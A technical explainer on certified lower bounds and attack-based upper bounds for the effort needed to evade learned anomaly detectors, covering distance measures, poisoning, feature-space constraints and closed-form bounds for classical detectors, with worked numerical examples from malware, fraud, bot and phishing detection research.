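# Lower bounds on the effort needed to evade a learned anomaly detector

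## What evading an anomaly detector means, and what a lower bound on the effort says

An anomaly detector, sometimes called an outlier detector or a one-class classifier, is a rule learned from examples of normal data that flags inputs unlike those examples. Security teams run such detectors on network traffic and executable files, banks run them on card payments, and engineers run them on readings from industrial machines. They are useful for security because they need no examples of attacks, so they can catch types of intrusion that nobody has seen before. But an attacker can keep altering a malicious input until the detector accepts it. A lower bound on the evasion effort is an amount of change, together with a proof that no smaller change gets the input accepted.

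### Score, threshold and acceptance region

A score function s gives each input x a number s(x), which is higher for more unusual inputs. The detector flags x when s(x) is greater than a threshold t and accepts it otherwise. The inputs with s(x) ≤ t make up the acceptance region.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the ideal case, in which we know the probability density of normal data. The anomaly score can then be the negative logarithm of that density, and the acceptance region is the smallest set that contains at least a fraction 1 − α of normal data. The operator chooses α, the false alarm rate, which is the fraction of normal inputs that the detector flags. For a single measurement that follows the standard bell curve, with α at 5%, the acceptance region is roughly the interval from −1.96 to 1.96.

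In practice nobody knows the density, so the operator scores a batch of normal inputs and sets the threshold at the value that only a share α of them exceed. With 10,000 inputs and a tolerance of 1%, 100 inputs score above the threshold. A finite batch gives only an estimate of the false alarm rate, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) supplies a confidence bound on the true rate, as a function of the threshold, for any detector. The batch may also contain unnoticed anomalies. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that their high scores usually push the threshold up, so the real false alarm rate ends up below the intended one. The acceptance region is then larger than the operator intended, and the detector misses more anomalies.

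The miss rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector accepts. Raising the false alarm rate α lowers the miss rate by shrinking the acceptance region. This suits fraud detection or medical diagnosis, where a miss can do serious harm. It suits a monitoring system less well, because with a million events a day, even an α of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day.

### The minimal evasion cost

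Take an input x that the detector flags. The adversary is looking for some other input x′ that the detector accepts, and pays for the difference between the two. Write cost(x, x′) for the price. The minimal evasion cost of x is the lowest price at which any accepted input is to be had:

minimal evasion cost of x = minimum of cost(x, x′) over all x′ with s(x′) ≤ t

The idea goes back to Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, who called the quantity the minimal adversarial cost and defined it for any classifier that sorts inputs into malicious and harmless. Their running example is a spammer who starts with the email that has the best sales pitch. Every edit makes the email sell a little worse, and some edits, such as removing the product's name, hurt more than others. In card fraud, the cost is the purchases that the thief forgoes to stay unnoticed. Lowd and Meek mainly wanted to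 know how many queries an adversary needs to get near the minimum cost. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, applied the definition to a wider family of classifiers that includes several anomaly detectors, such as those with a spherical boundary.

Suppose a spherical detector accepts every point within radius r of a centre c and flags the rest, so that its score s(x) is the distance from x to c and its threshold is r. Suppose also that effort is measured as straight-line distance, which is one choice among several. The easiest way to evade the detector is to move a flagged input x straight towards c and stop at the edge of the sphere, so the minimal effort is the distance from x to c, minus r. No accepted point x′ is closer to x, because the distance from x to c is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from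 x′ to c, and the distance from x′ to c is at most r. For example, if c is the origin, r = 5 and x = (6, 8), then x lies 10 from the centre, the nearest accepted point is (3, 4), and the minimal effort is 5.

The effort needed to evade a detector depends on the threshold as well as the input. On the bell curve above, an input at 4 is 2.04 from the acceptance region when the operator tolerates 5% false alarms, but only 1.42 from it at 1%, because the edge moves out to about 2.58. Tolerating more false alarms increases the distance. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that shifting the threshold far enough makes the proved distances infinite, but the classifier then labels every harmless input as malicious. A bound on evasion effort therefore means little without the corresponding false alarm rate.

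### A floor from proofs, a ceiling from attacks

For a neural network, no formula gives the nearest accepted point, so the minimal evasion cost has to be bounded from above and below. Any known evasion gives an upper bound. For the spherical detector, moving to the accepted point (0, 5) has a cost of about 6.7, so the minimum is at most about 6.7. A lower bound requires an argument that covers all accepted points. A crude one is that no accepted point has a second coordinate above 5, while x has 8 there, so every evasion must change that coordinate by at least 3. The true minimum is 5, which lies between the two bounds. Nelson and colleagues state the general relation in the same way. Their upper bound is the cost of a known accepted instance, and their lower bound is a cost up to which the classifier flags every instance.

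The floor is the certified lower bound, or the certified radius when it describes a distance around one input. The ceiling is the attack-based upper bound. Relying on the proof is safer for a defender, because a weak proof understates the effort needed to evade the detector, while a weak attack overstates it.

A search that finds no evasion gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effort needed, because an evasion may exist at a point the search did not try. A well-documented example comes from out-of-distribution detection, which is anomaly detection for a classifier (recognising inputs unrelated to the data it was trained on). Two defences, ATOM and ACET, were published with claims of near-perfect detection under attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked the published models again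 with a broader set of methods. Their budget ε, the largest change the adversary may make, was only about a third of the one assumed in training the models. Without an attack, one ATOM model scored a photograph of a house number as more anomalous than a normal image in 93.6% of pairs of the two. Under the new attacks, this fell to 0.2%. One ACET model did far better under attack, at 80% or more on each of the four test sets, but nobody had a proof for that model either, and a stronger attack may exist.

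Such searches fail because most attacks follow the slope of the score downhill, and training for robustness flattens the score around anomalous inputs. Where the slope is exactly zero, the search has no direction to follow, even if an accepted point is close by. Meinke and colleagues dealt with this by starting from many different points and adding an attack that doesn't use slopes.

When a proved lower bound is far below the smallest successful change an attack has found, it can be hard to tell which of the two is far from the true minimum. *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Peck, Roels and colleagues, 2017) derived lower bounds for image classifiers. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2017), one reviewer objected that the changes found by a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, were several orders of magnitude larger than the proved bounds. The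 reviewer wrote that the bounds might be loose or the attack might be too crude to come near the true minimum, and suggested trying better attacks. Better attacks can settle the question only if they find smaller changes that still fool the classifier.

### Which inputs have to hold their label

Researchers who study robust classifiers usually seek certificates for inputs of every class, guaranteeing, for example, that small changes to a picture of a cat won't change its label. A detector used for security only needs a guarantee that the malicious inputs it flags will stay flagged after small changes. As Pfrommer and colleagues note, a spammer only tries to turn "spam" into "not spam", and the same holds for malware, malicious network traffic and financial fraud. The guarantee doesn't need to cover normal inputs, which may become flagged after a small change.

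Meinke and colleagues train the certified part of their detector to resist changes only to foreign images, not normal ones, because robustness on normal data is known to reduce accuracy. They also doubt that such robustness is always desirable. A normal photograph with some camera noise should still count as normal, but other changes of the same size may make it so atypical that the detector should arguably flag it.

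In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) distinguish integrity attacks, which get an intrusion accepted, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable and its administrators may switch it off. A lower bound on the effort needed to evade a detector applies only to integrity attacks.

A lower bound also covers only the inputs that the detector flags. A malicious input already inside the acceptance region needs no effort to evade detection, and one just outside needs almost none. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) notes that when a detector's score can change only at a limited rate, an attacker can disguise only anomalies that were already nearly normal, while grossly abnormal ones need large and perhaps impractical changes. How many malicious inputs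 are easy to disguise depends on the data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* gives the example of a dog whose fur resembles a certain cat's. Pixel by pixel, pictures of the two can be closer than pictures of two breeds of cat. If a detector uses raw pixels to flag anything that isn't a cat, that dog lies near its acceptance region, and a better proof of the bound doesn't change this.

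### When the detector moves instead of the input

In an evasion attack, the adversary changes the input but not the detector. Nelson and colleagues explicitly assume that the classifier is fixed, so the training data no longer matter. In a poisoning attack, the adversary adds inputs to the detector's training data to shift its acceptance region. Barreno and colleagues call attacks that influence training "causative" and attacks that only probe or analyse the finished detector "exploratory".

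The causative analysis uses a spherical detector with a fixed radius, centred on the mean of its training data, that retrains on whatever it has accepted. To get a particular intrusion accepted, the adversary places points on the edge of the sphere, where the line from the centre to the intrusion crosses it. The detector accepts these points and retrains on them, which shifts the mean towards the intrusion. The adversary repeats this until the sphere contains the intrusion. In the numerical example, once the centre has moved from the origin to (3, 4), the input (6, 8) lies at distance 5 and is accepted unaltered, so the minimum effort needed to evade detection with that input has fallen from 5 to 0.

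A certified lower bound on evasion effort applies only to a specific trained detector and threshold, so it is no longer guaranteed if either changes. Poisoning effort needs a different unit, and Barreno and colleagues measure it by the number of points the attacker plants.

### AUROC, and the threshold in use

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input as more anomalous than a random normal one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) adopted the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

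In the worst-case version of this measure, each anomalous input may first move anywhere within the budget, and a pair counts as correctly ranked only if the anomaly still gets a higher anomaly score than the normal input after the most damaging move. Computing this exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so here too there is a lower and an upper bound. Meinke and colleagues get the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound, called the guaranteed AUROC, from interval bound propagation. This method computes, layer by layer, a range containing every output of the network for inputs within the budget.

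The detector ProoD combines an ordinary image classifier with a small certified network that separates normal images from anomalies. In one test, the normal images show animals, the anomalies are 400 photographs of aircraft, and the adversary may change each pixel by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The miss rates below are for a threshold that flags 5% of normal images.

| Detector and measure | No attack | Attacks tried | Proved |
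|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD, AUROC | 0.998 | 0.679 | at least 0.674 |
| ProoD, miss rate | 0.5% | 100% | at most 100% |
| Certified network alone, AUROC | 0.928 | 0.896 | at least 0.893 |
| Certified network alone, miss rate | 51.0% | 66.5% | at most 67.8% |

ProoD's guaranteed AUROC is well above chance and nearly tight, yet the attacks got every aircraft accepted at the threshold. These results are compatible. Suppose the adversary can lower every anomaly's score to a level that 67% of normal inputs stay below. The AUROC is then 0.67. But a threshold with 5% false alarms is the level that 95% of normal inputs stay below, so every anomaly falls below it and is accepted. To catch them, the operator would have to flag about a third of normal inputs.

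The AUROC is the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, and most of that range is irrelevant to an operator who tolerates 5%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, similarly criticise the usual metrics for giving the threshold too little consideration, and propose one that penalises poor separation between the scores of normal and anomalous inputs. At the 5% threshold, only the certified network keeps a guarantee, which is that at least 32% of the aircraft stay flagged whatever the adversary does within the budget. The tradeoff is that it misses half of them when nobody is attacking.

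Pfrommer and colleagues avoid the averaging. They record the share of malicious inputs that the classifier provably keeps flagged at each threshold and radius, which gives a surface. An operator can fix the tolerable false alarm rate and see how the guarantee shrinks as the radius grows. Computing this surface is easy for their own architecture, but they say it is computationally prohibitive for conventional certification methods. Their comparisons with other methods therefore use a single threshold, where the classifier is equally accurate on both classes.

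## How the size of a change is measured

A proved radius has a unit, and the same detector can seem hard to evade in one unit and easy to evade in another. Choosing a unit also means making an assumption about the adversary, because the unit determines which changes count as easy to make.

### Norms

Write δ for the change x′ − x, and δ₁, …, δ_d for the changes to the d separate features. Most proofs use one of three norms:

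- the ℓ1 norm, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, which adds up all the changes
- the ℓ2 norm, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which is straight-line distance
- the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest single |δᵢ|

The ℓ1 norm suits an adversary who pays for each unit of change, such as a bot operator who buys likes and retweets. The ℓ∞ norm suits one who can alter every feature as easily as one, provided that none changes much, such as someone who shifts every pixel of a photograph by an invisible amount. The ℓ2 norm lies between the two. It counts one large change as greater than many small ones with the same total, which fits faint noise spread over a signal, though researchers often choose it because it is convenient in proofs.

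The nearest accepted point depends on the norm. For the spherical detector of radius 5 and the flagged input (6, 8), the smallest change that evades detection has size 5 in ℓ2 and leads to the point (3, 4). In ℓ1 its size is about 6.93, leading to (3.54, 3.54), and in ℓ∞ it is about 3.61, leading to (2.39, 4.39).

With two features, the three measures stay within a factor of two of each other, but with thousands of features they can differ by much more. If each of d features changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most ε√d. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and √3,072 is about 55.4. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps of brightness) therefore allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74. The limit of 0.01 in the aircraft test allows up to about 0.55.

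The same inequalities convert floors. Suppose a proof shows that every evasion of a detector for such images costs at least R in one norm. The guarantees in the other norms are then:

| Norm used in the proof | Floor in ℓ1 | Floor in ℓ2 | Floor in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | R | R/55.4 | R/3,072 |
| ℓ2 | R | R | R/55.4 |
| ℓ∞ | R | R | R |

An ℓ2 floor of 0.5 guarantees only 0.009 in ℓ∞, a little over two steps of brightness. An ℓ∞ floor carries over to ℓ2 unchanged, but ℓ∞ floors are small numbers. A floor of 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees only 0.031 in ℓ2, because the adversary may put the whole change into one colour value. The smallest change that evades the detector may be much larger in the second norm than the converted floor, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

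*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) computed lower bounds in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for a linear model that labels Twitter accounts as bots or humans. For a linear score w·x + b with its threshold at zero, the exact distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by a measure of the weights that depends on the norm. Under ℓ1, the adversary does best to change only the feature whose weight has the largest absolute value, so the divisor is that value. Under ℓ∞, the adversary changes every feature, so the divisor is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The lower bounds averaged 2.18 in ℓ1, 0.52 in ℓ2 and 0.059 in ℓ∞.

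We can interpret these averages by comparing them with the smallest edit an adversary can make. The model splits each numeric feature into 20 ranges and gives each range its own bit, so moving a value to another range clears one bit and sets another. That edit has size 2 in ℓ1, 1.41 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. The average ℓ1 lower bound is slightly more than the size of one such edit. The average ℓ∞ lower bound is only about 6% of that size, so any edit would exceed it.

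### Prices and normal spread

Plain norms give a unit of change in every feature the same weight, which makes little sense for a payment record that combines a dollar amount with a type of phone. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a $200 fraudulent payment from an Android phone. It is unclear whether changing the amount to $201 or the phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", and imperceptibility doesn't matter to a thief who gets $2,000 through. The paper proposes measuring a change by what it costs the adversary.

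The simplest measure that accounts for the effort of changing each feature is a weighted ℓ1 norm, c₁|δ₁| + … + c_d|δ_d|, where cᵢ is the effort needed to move feature i by one unit. Kireev and colleagues allow different weights for raising and lowering a feature. For a categorical feature, such as the type of card, they use the lowest effort of any possible switch. This may underestimate the adversary's effort but never overestimates it, so the region within a given effort limit contains every change the adversary can make within that limit. They use the region to train classifiers and then attack those classifiers, but they don't prove a lower bound on the effort needed for evasion. A lower bound proved over the same region would also hold for the true effort.

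For the same reason, a defender doesn't need to know the adversary's prices exactly. Underestimating them gives a floor that is lower than it could be but still valid. An adversary who wants a profit won't spend more on disguising a payment than the payment brings in, so the budget can also vary with the amount at stake. A $2,000 fraud calls for a higher floor than a $200 one.

Adding up the prices of individual feature changes can overstate what an attacker pays when one purchase changes several features. For example, an old social media account bought on a darknet market comes with its age, likes and retweets, and the sum of their separate prices may exceed the price of the account. Kireev and colleagues treat the features as independent for simplicity, so anyone using such prices to set a lower bound in dollars would first have to check which features can be bought together.

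When nobody knows how much effort each feature takes to change, the size of a change can be measured relative to the spread of normal data. The basic version divides the change in each feature by that feature's standard deviation among normal inputs. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation. It equals √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where δ is the vector of changes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal data. Suppose two features each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by 1 has a Mahalanobis length of about 1.03, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has a length of about 4.47, although both changes have the same ℓ2 length. The measure fits an adversary who wants to be inconspicuous and finds it easy to move in directions where normal data vary. It has no direct connection with the money or labour a change requires. In this example, a lower bound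 of M on Mahalanobis length guarantees a lower bound of only about 0.32M on ℓ2 length, because the adversary may move in the direction where normal data vary least.

Bilal, Tariq and Ahmed (2026), in *NOS-Gate*, use the basic version in an anomaly detector for home internet gateways. The detector expresses 14 traffic features in standard deviations from their running means and combines them with an ℓ2 norm. The means and standard deviations keep updating slowly while the detector is in use, so the measured size of the same change can vary over time. A patient adversary might gradually inflate the standard deviations to make a change measure smaller, and Bilal and colleagues leave the systematic handling of such drift to future work. A lower bound in these units therefore holds only while the running statistics stay fixed.

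### Programs, text and timing

The Hamming distance between two equal-length sequences of bytes or letters is the number of positions at which they differ. It suits an adversary who overwrites content in place, but it can overstate the size of a change made by insertion. Turning "abcdef" into "xabcde" takes one insertion at the front and one deletion at the end, but the two strings differ in all six positions.

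The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. It is 2 in this example. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) argue for using edit distance in malware detection. They point out that the usual norms fit programs badly because a byte can't be changed by −0.09. They certify robustness to edits by averaging a classifier's predictions over random deletions. Because substitutions count as edits, the edit distance never exceeds the Hamming distance, so a lower bound on edit distance is also a lower bound on Hamming distance, but a Hamming bound gives no protection against insertions.

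Huang and colleagues call edit distance a reasonable proxy for the effort required by attacks that make many small edits one after another, since the number of edits grows roughly with the number of rounds. It is a worse proxy when an adversary pastes in a long block of code with one command. Huang and colleagues can also count edits to whole machine instructions instead of bytes, which is closer to what a programmer changes.

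Readings taken over time raise a similar problem, because a delay misaligns every later reading. Dynamic time warping handles this by aligning the two series before comparing them. An alignment pairs readings from one series with readings from the other, starting with the first reading of each and ending with the last. It keeps the readings in order and skips none, but it may pair one reading with several. The distance is the smallest ℓ2 length of the differences between paired readings that any such alignment gives.

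The series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) contain the same pulse one step apart. Their ℓ2 distance is 1.41, and their warping distance is 0. Using the warping distance assumes that the adversary can delay, stretch or compress events without effort, which is wrong if the detector checks the timing against a clock the adversary cannot influence.

In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) use this distance for anomaly detectors. Pairing readings taken at the same time is always a permitted alignment, so the warping distance never exceeds the ℓ2 distance, and a warping floor is also an ℓ2 floor. To derive a warping floor from an ℓ2 floor, Liu and colleagues start with a proof that every evasion is more than r away in ℓ2. They then look for the smallest warping distance that any series more than r away can have, or a provable lower bound on it. Every evasion has at least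 this warping distance. The resulting floor can be 0, as in the pulse example when the ℓ2 floor is below 1.41, because the shifted pulse lies outside the proved region but has a warping distance of 0.

For network traffic, the lengths of the gaps between packets may matter more than the order of the gaps. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of gaps is the smallest average change in gap length needed to turn one set into the other. If the sets are the same size, this equals the average absolute difference between corresponding gaps after both sets are sorted. For example, gaps of 10, 10, 10 and 50 milliseconds are at a distance of 15 milliseconds from four gaps of 20 milliseconds.

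Bilal and colleagues use this measure to limit an adversary who reshapes the timing of malicious traffic, but they compare the altered traffic with a sample of normal traffic instead of with the original attack. A small budget therefore makes the adversary's task harder, because the altered traffic has to resemble normal traffic closely. The budget sets how stealthy the traffic must be, but it gives no lower bound on the effort needed to make it that stealthy. The limit also applies only to quarter-second windows with at least two packets. The median flow in their simulations sends about 4.7 packets a second, or 1.2 per window, so the limit doesn't cover many windows.

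### The cheapest path of permitted edits

Each of these distances also assigns a size to changes that no series of real edits could produce. Kulynych and colleagues instead measure a change by the edits needed to make it. In their transformation graph, each node is an input that the adversary can produce, and each arrow is a permitted edit with a weight. The minimal evasion cost of x is the smallest total weight of any path from x to an accepted input.

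A search that always extends the path with the lowest total weight so far will find this minimum, but it may have to visit a very large number of nodes. The A* algorithm usually visits fewer. It ranks each partly edited input by the weight of the edits already made plus an estimate of the weight of the edits still needed. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining weight, the first accepted input to reach the top of the ranking has the lowest total weight, because every alternative would have a total at least as high. When edit weights are distances in some norm, a certified lower bound in that norm is such an estimate. A loose lower bound that ignores the real constraints can therefore help to compute the exact minimum under them.

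On the bot detector, A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than the plain search. Multiplying its estimate of the remaining change by 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude. The evasion it finds may then be up to five times as large as the smallest possible one, so a fifth of its size is a certified lower bound. In practice, these faster searches found the smallest evasion almost every time.

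Kulynych and colleagues ran the search on 41 accounts that the classifier labelled as bots. An edit moved one feature to a neighbouring range, or added or removed an app. Evasion took 2.2 edits on average, and 3.9 when the adversary wanted the classifier to be at least 75% confident that the account was human. For some accounts, the minimum was 26 times as high as the ℓ1 floor that ignores the constraints, and 486 times as high in the high-confidence version. Part of the reason must be that an adversary can't make a fraction of an edit. An account almost on the boundary has a floor near zero but still needs one whole edit.

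They also priced the edits in dollars, at about $2 for a ghost-written tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. The adversary could add these but not remove them. Under those rules, an evasion existed for 70% of the accounts, at an average minimum cost of $35.70 and a maximum of $281.60. These lower bounds apply to an adversary limited to those edits at 2018 prices. Someone who can also change the account's age, or buy likes for less, may pay less.

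In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) computed the exact minimum effort needed for phishing websites to evade detection. They describe each site by 30 features, each valued at −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of legitimate sites). The adversary may only raise values, which means removing suspicious signs. The effort of each edit is measured by how long it takes, and one unit is an edit that the operator of a phishing campaign can make within a day.

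| Kind of feature | Examples | One step up | From −1 to +1 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | where links point, security certificate | 1 | 2 | hours to days |
| Partly tied to the domain | length of registration, Google indexing | 3 | 6 | days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | age of domain, DNS record, traffic | 4 | 8 | weeks to months |

In a stricter version of the table of effort scores for edits, infrastructure features can never reach +1. The search covered every combination of edits with a total score of up to 18, for 300 phishing sites that all four tested classifiers had detected.

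The median minimal cost was 2 for each classifier, although their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. A change with a cost of 2 can be as little as getting one free certificate. Three features accounted for 78–98% of all edits. When Allagan and colleagues kept only eight features, mostly infrastructure but including the certificate, the median stayed at 2 and almost every lowest-cost evasion began with the certificate. Some sites had no evasion within the budget, but only under the stricter costs. This was true of 17–19% of sites for the three classifiers built from decision trees and of none for logistic regression. The median for the remaining sites was still 2.

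The median of 2 depends on the effort values assigned to edits, and it doubles to 4 when the values for surface edits double. Allagan and colleagues also conclude that no classifier can raise the effort of evasion above that of the easiest edit while that edit remains available. Their proposition is weaker. It holds that if a certain share of detected sites can escape with a single edit of this kind, at least that share needs no more effort than that edit takes. The size of the share depends on the classifier, and the evidence that it tends to be large comes from four classifiers, none of which was trained to resist evasion.

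All four are supervised classifiers, trained on labelled examples of both phishing and legitimate sites. The search uses only a detector's decisions, so it would also work on an anomaly detector, but the median might no longer be 2.

An exact minimum is also exact only for the permitted edits. Besides removing suspicious signs, real phishers can add harmless-looking content or write a page so that the software computes its features incorrectly. Allagan and colleagues note that more options can lower the minimum but never raise it, and they expect that fewer sites, or none, would be left without a way to evade detection. Their minimums are therefore upper bounds on the minimum for a more capable adversary.

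### Features and working objects

A detector scores a list of features, but the adversary has to produce a file or a stream of packets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the mapping from object to features as one that, for software, usually has no inverse. An attack on the features may yield a vector that the detector accepts even though the adversary cannot build a program with those features.

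Some vectors cannot occur in real data. For example, TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data, and only TCP packets carry TCP flags, so a real UDP flow never has TCP flags set. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) ran standard attacks on network intrusion and phishing data and found that up to 82% of the altered inputs broke rules of this kind. Enforcing the rules raised the accuracy of the attacked models by up to 34%.

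Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a real attack. The adversary must have a way to make the change, and the changed object must still do what it did before, look plausible to a person, and survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these requirements also changes features that the adversary didn't intend to change. For example, a program that gains a call to a system function also needs valid parameters for the call and the libraries it relies on. These side effects can raise or lower the detector's score, and the adversary usually can't compute them in advance.

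It is hard to verify that a changed program is still harmful, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preserved behaviour as passing a chosen set of tests. Traffic is simpler to check, and Bilal and colleagues require a malicious flow to deliver a minimum number of bytes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that published attacks that alter real packets were not tested to see whether the result is still malicious. The effort such an attack takes isn't yet an upper bound on the minimum effort needed for evasion, because the altered traffic may be harmless.

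This objection is less of a problem for a lower bound. If the detector accepts no vector within distance R of x, then it accepts no working malicious object whose features lie within R of x, because the features of working objects are only some of the possible vectors. Pierazzi and colleagues prove the general result that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the features exists. Impossible vectors, side effects and the need to preserve harm can therefore make the required change larger than the proved bound, but not smaller.

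A proof can give a higher lower bound by excluding feature vectors as impossible, but the bound fails if the adversary can break the restriction that excludes them. Sheatsley and colleagues learn such restrictions from data by listing every conceivable rule and deleting those that some observed input breaks. In their small example with two yes-or-no features, the data contain one input with both features on and one with both off, so the surviving rule is that the features always agree. A lower bound that relies on this rule is invalid if an adversary can produce an input where they differ. A bound also fails if the list of edits omits one that the adversary can make, or overstates the effort an edit takes.

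Requiring too much harm has the same effect, because a lower bound computed only for traffic that delivers a set number of bytes doesn't apply to an adversary willing to steal data more slowly. Kireev and colleagues drop the usual condition that a changed input must keep its true label, because any change within an adversary's budget that achieves the adversary's goal is a threat.

A lower bound on the size of a change can be valid and still be a poor measure of the effort needed to make it. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two detectors of Android malware, DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an adversary has to change more features. Their program transplants working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. It evaded both detectors, taking only a few minutes per app on average.

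## Exact and closed-form bounds for classical detectors

Many anomaly detectors in everyday use score an input without a neural network. They use its distance from a centre, from a plane fitted to the normal data or from the most similar normal example, or the number of random splits needed to separate it from everything else. For most of these scores, a few lines of algebra give a lower bound on the effort needed to evade the detector, and sometimes the exact amount.

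### Dividing the margin by the steepest slope

Suppose a score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, so that |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs x and x′. L is then a Lipschitz constant of the score. To get a flagged input x accepted, the adversary has to bring the score down from s(x) to the threshold t or lower. Each unit of distance lowers it by at most L, so

minimal evasion cost of x ≥ (s(x) − t) / L

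The margin is s(x) − t. With a score of 7, a threshold of 4 and L = 1.5, every evasion requires an effort of at least (7 − 4)/1.5 = 2.

*EcoDefender* (2025), which describes an anomaly detector for internet-of-things gateways, states the rule as a defender would use it: if the score exceeds the threshold by more than L times the budget ε, no change within the budget gets the input accepted. The paper's own robustness tests, such as smoothing packet rates and padding durations, are experiments rather than proofs.

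*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proved a version of the bound for classifiers whose outputs vary smoothly with the input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended it to functions with kinks. The constant depends on the norm used to measure the change to the input. For ℓ2 it is the greatest length of the score's gradient, for ℓ1 the score's largest absolute rate of change with respect to any single feature, and for ℓ∞ the largest sum of these absolute rates over all features. For a linear score, these constants are the divisors given earlier, and the bound is exact.

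If a score is steep elsewhere but nearly flat around x, a single L for the whole space gives a needlessly low floor. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore use L_R, the steepest slope within a distance R of x. For a detector, their argument gives a floor equal to the smaller of (s(x) − t)/L_R and R. The cap at R is necessary because L_R doesn't limit the slope beyond that distance. One can try different values of R and keep the largest floor.

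The bound also depends on how the score is written. Suppose a spherical detector has radius 5 and flags the input (6, 8), which is exactly 5 from the acceptance region. With plain distance as the score, L is 1 and the rule gives 10 − 5 = 5. Many programs report the squared distance instead, which makes the score 100 and the threshold 25. The acceptance region is the same, but the squared distance gets steeper without limit, so no single L exists. The local version still applies, but its best lower bound is about 2.91. Taking square roots of the score and the threshold first recovers the bound of 5.

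### Distance to a centre, a subspace or a stored example

When a score s(x) is the distance from x to a fixed set of points, and the cost uses the same norm, the minimal evasion cost is exactly s(x) − t. The triangle inequality gives L = 1, so the cost can't be lower. The adversary achieves it by moving x straight toward the nearest point of the set and stopping at distance t from that point. The following costs for particular detectors come from this argument, not from published certificates.

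For a spherical detector with a fixed centre, the set is that centre, and the formula gives the cost found earlier.

A detector based on principal component analysis fits a flat subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) through the mean of the normal data, along the few directions in which the data vary most. The score is the residual, the ℓ2 distance from x to this subspace. Suppose two features normally rise and fall together, and the subspace is the line on which they are equal. The input (1, 5) has a residual of 4/√2, or about 2.83. At a threshold of 1, the minimum change needed for evasion is 1.83 in ℓ2, and the nearest accepted point is about (2.29, 3.71). The minimum is 2.59 in ℓ1, because the adversary has to narrow the gap between the features by that much in total, and half that, 1.29, in ℓ∞.

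The exact bound is of little use when an attack lies along the subspace. The input (1000, 1000) has a residual of zero however far it is from any normal example, so the detector accepts it unaltered. To catch such inputs, an operator has to add a second score that measures distance within the subspace.

The acceptance region of a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold t is a union of balls of radius t, one around each stored normal example. If the threshold is 0.9, an attacker must move an input that is 2.4 away from the nearest example by at least 1.5 to evade detection. At a fixed threshold, storing more examples can reduce this distance but never increase it, since each one adds a ball.

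Many detectors use the distance to the k-th nearest example instead, so that one odd example can't make everything near it acceptable. The constant is still 1, because a step of length d changes each distance, and so the k-th smallest, by at most d. But the bound may no longer be exact, since a step towards one neighbour can lead away from another. Suppose k is 2, the only stored examples are (3, 4) and (3, −4), and the flagged input is the origin, which is 5 away from both. At a threshold of 4.5, the rule gives a lower bound of 0.5, but the nearest point within 4.5 of both examples is about (0.94, 0), so evasion takes a step of about 0.94. At a threshold of 3.9, the rule gives 1.1, although evasion is impossible because no point lies within 3.9 of both examples.

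The exact minimum effort needed to evade a k-nearest-neighbour detector is the distance to the nearest point where k balls overlap. This distance is easy to find for one group of k examples, but the number of groups grows very quickly with the size of the training set.

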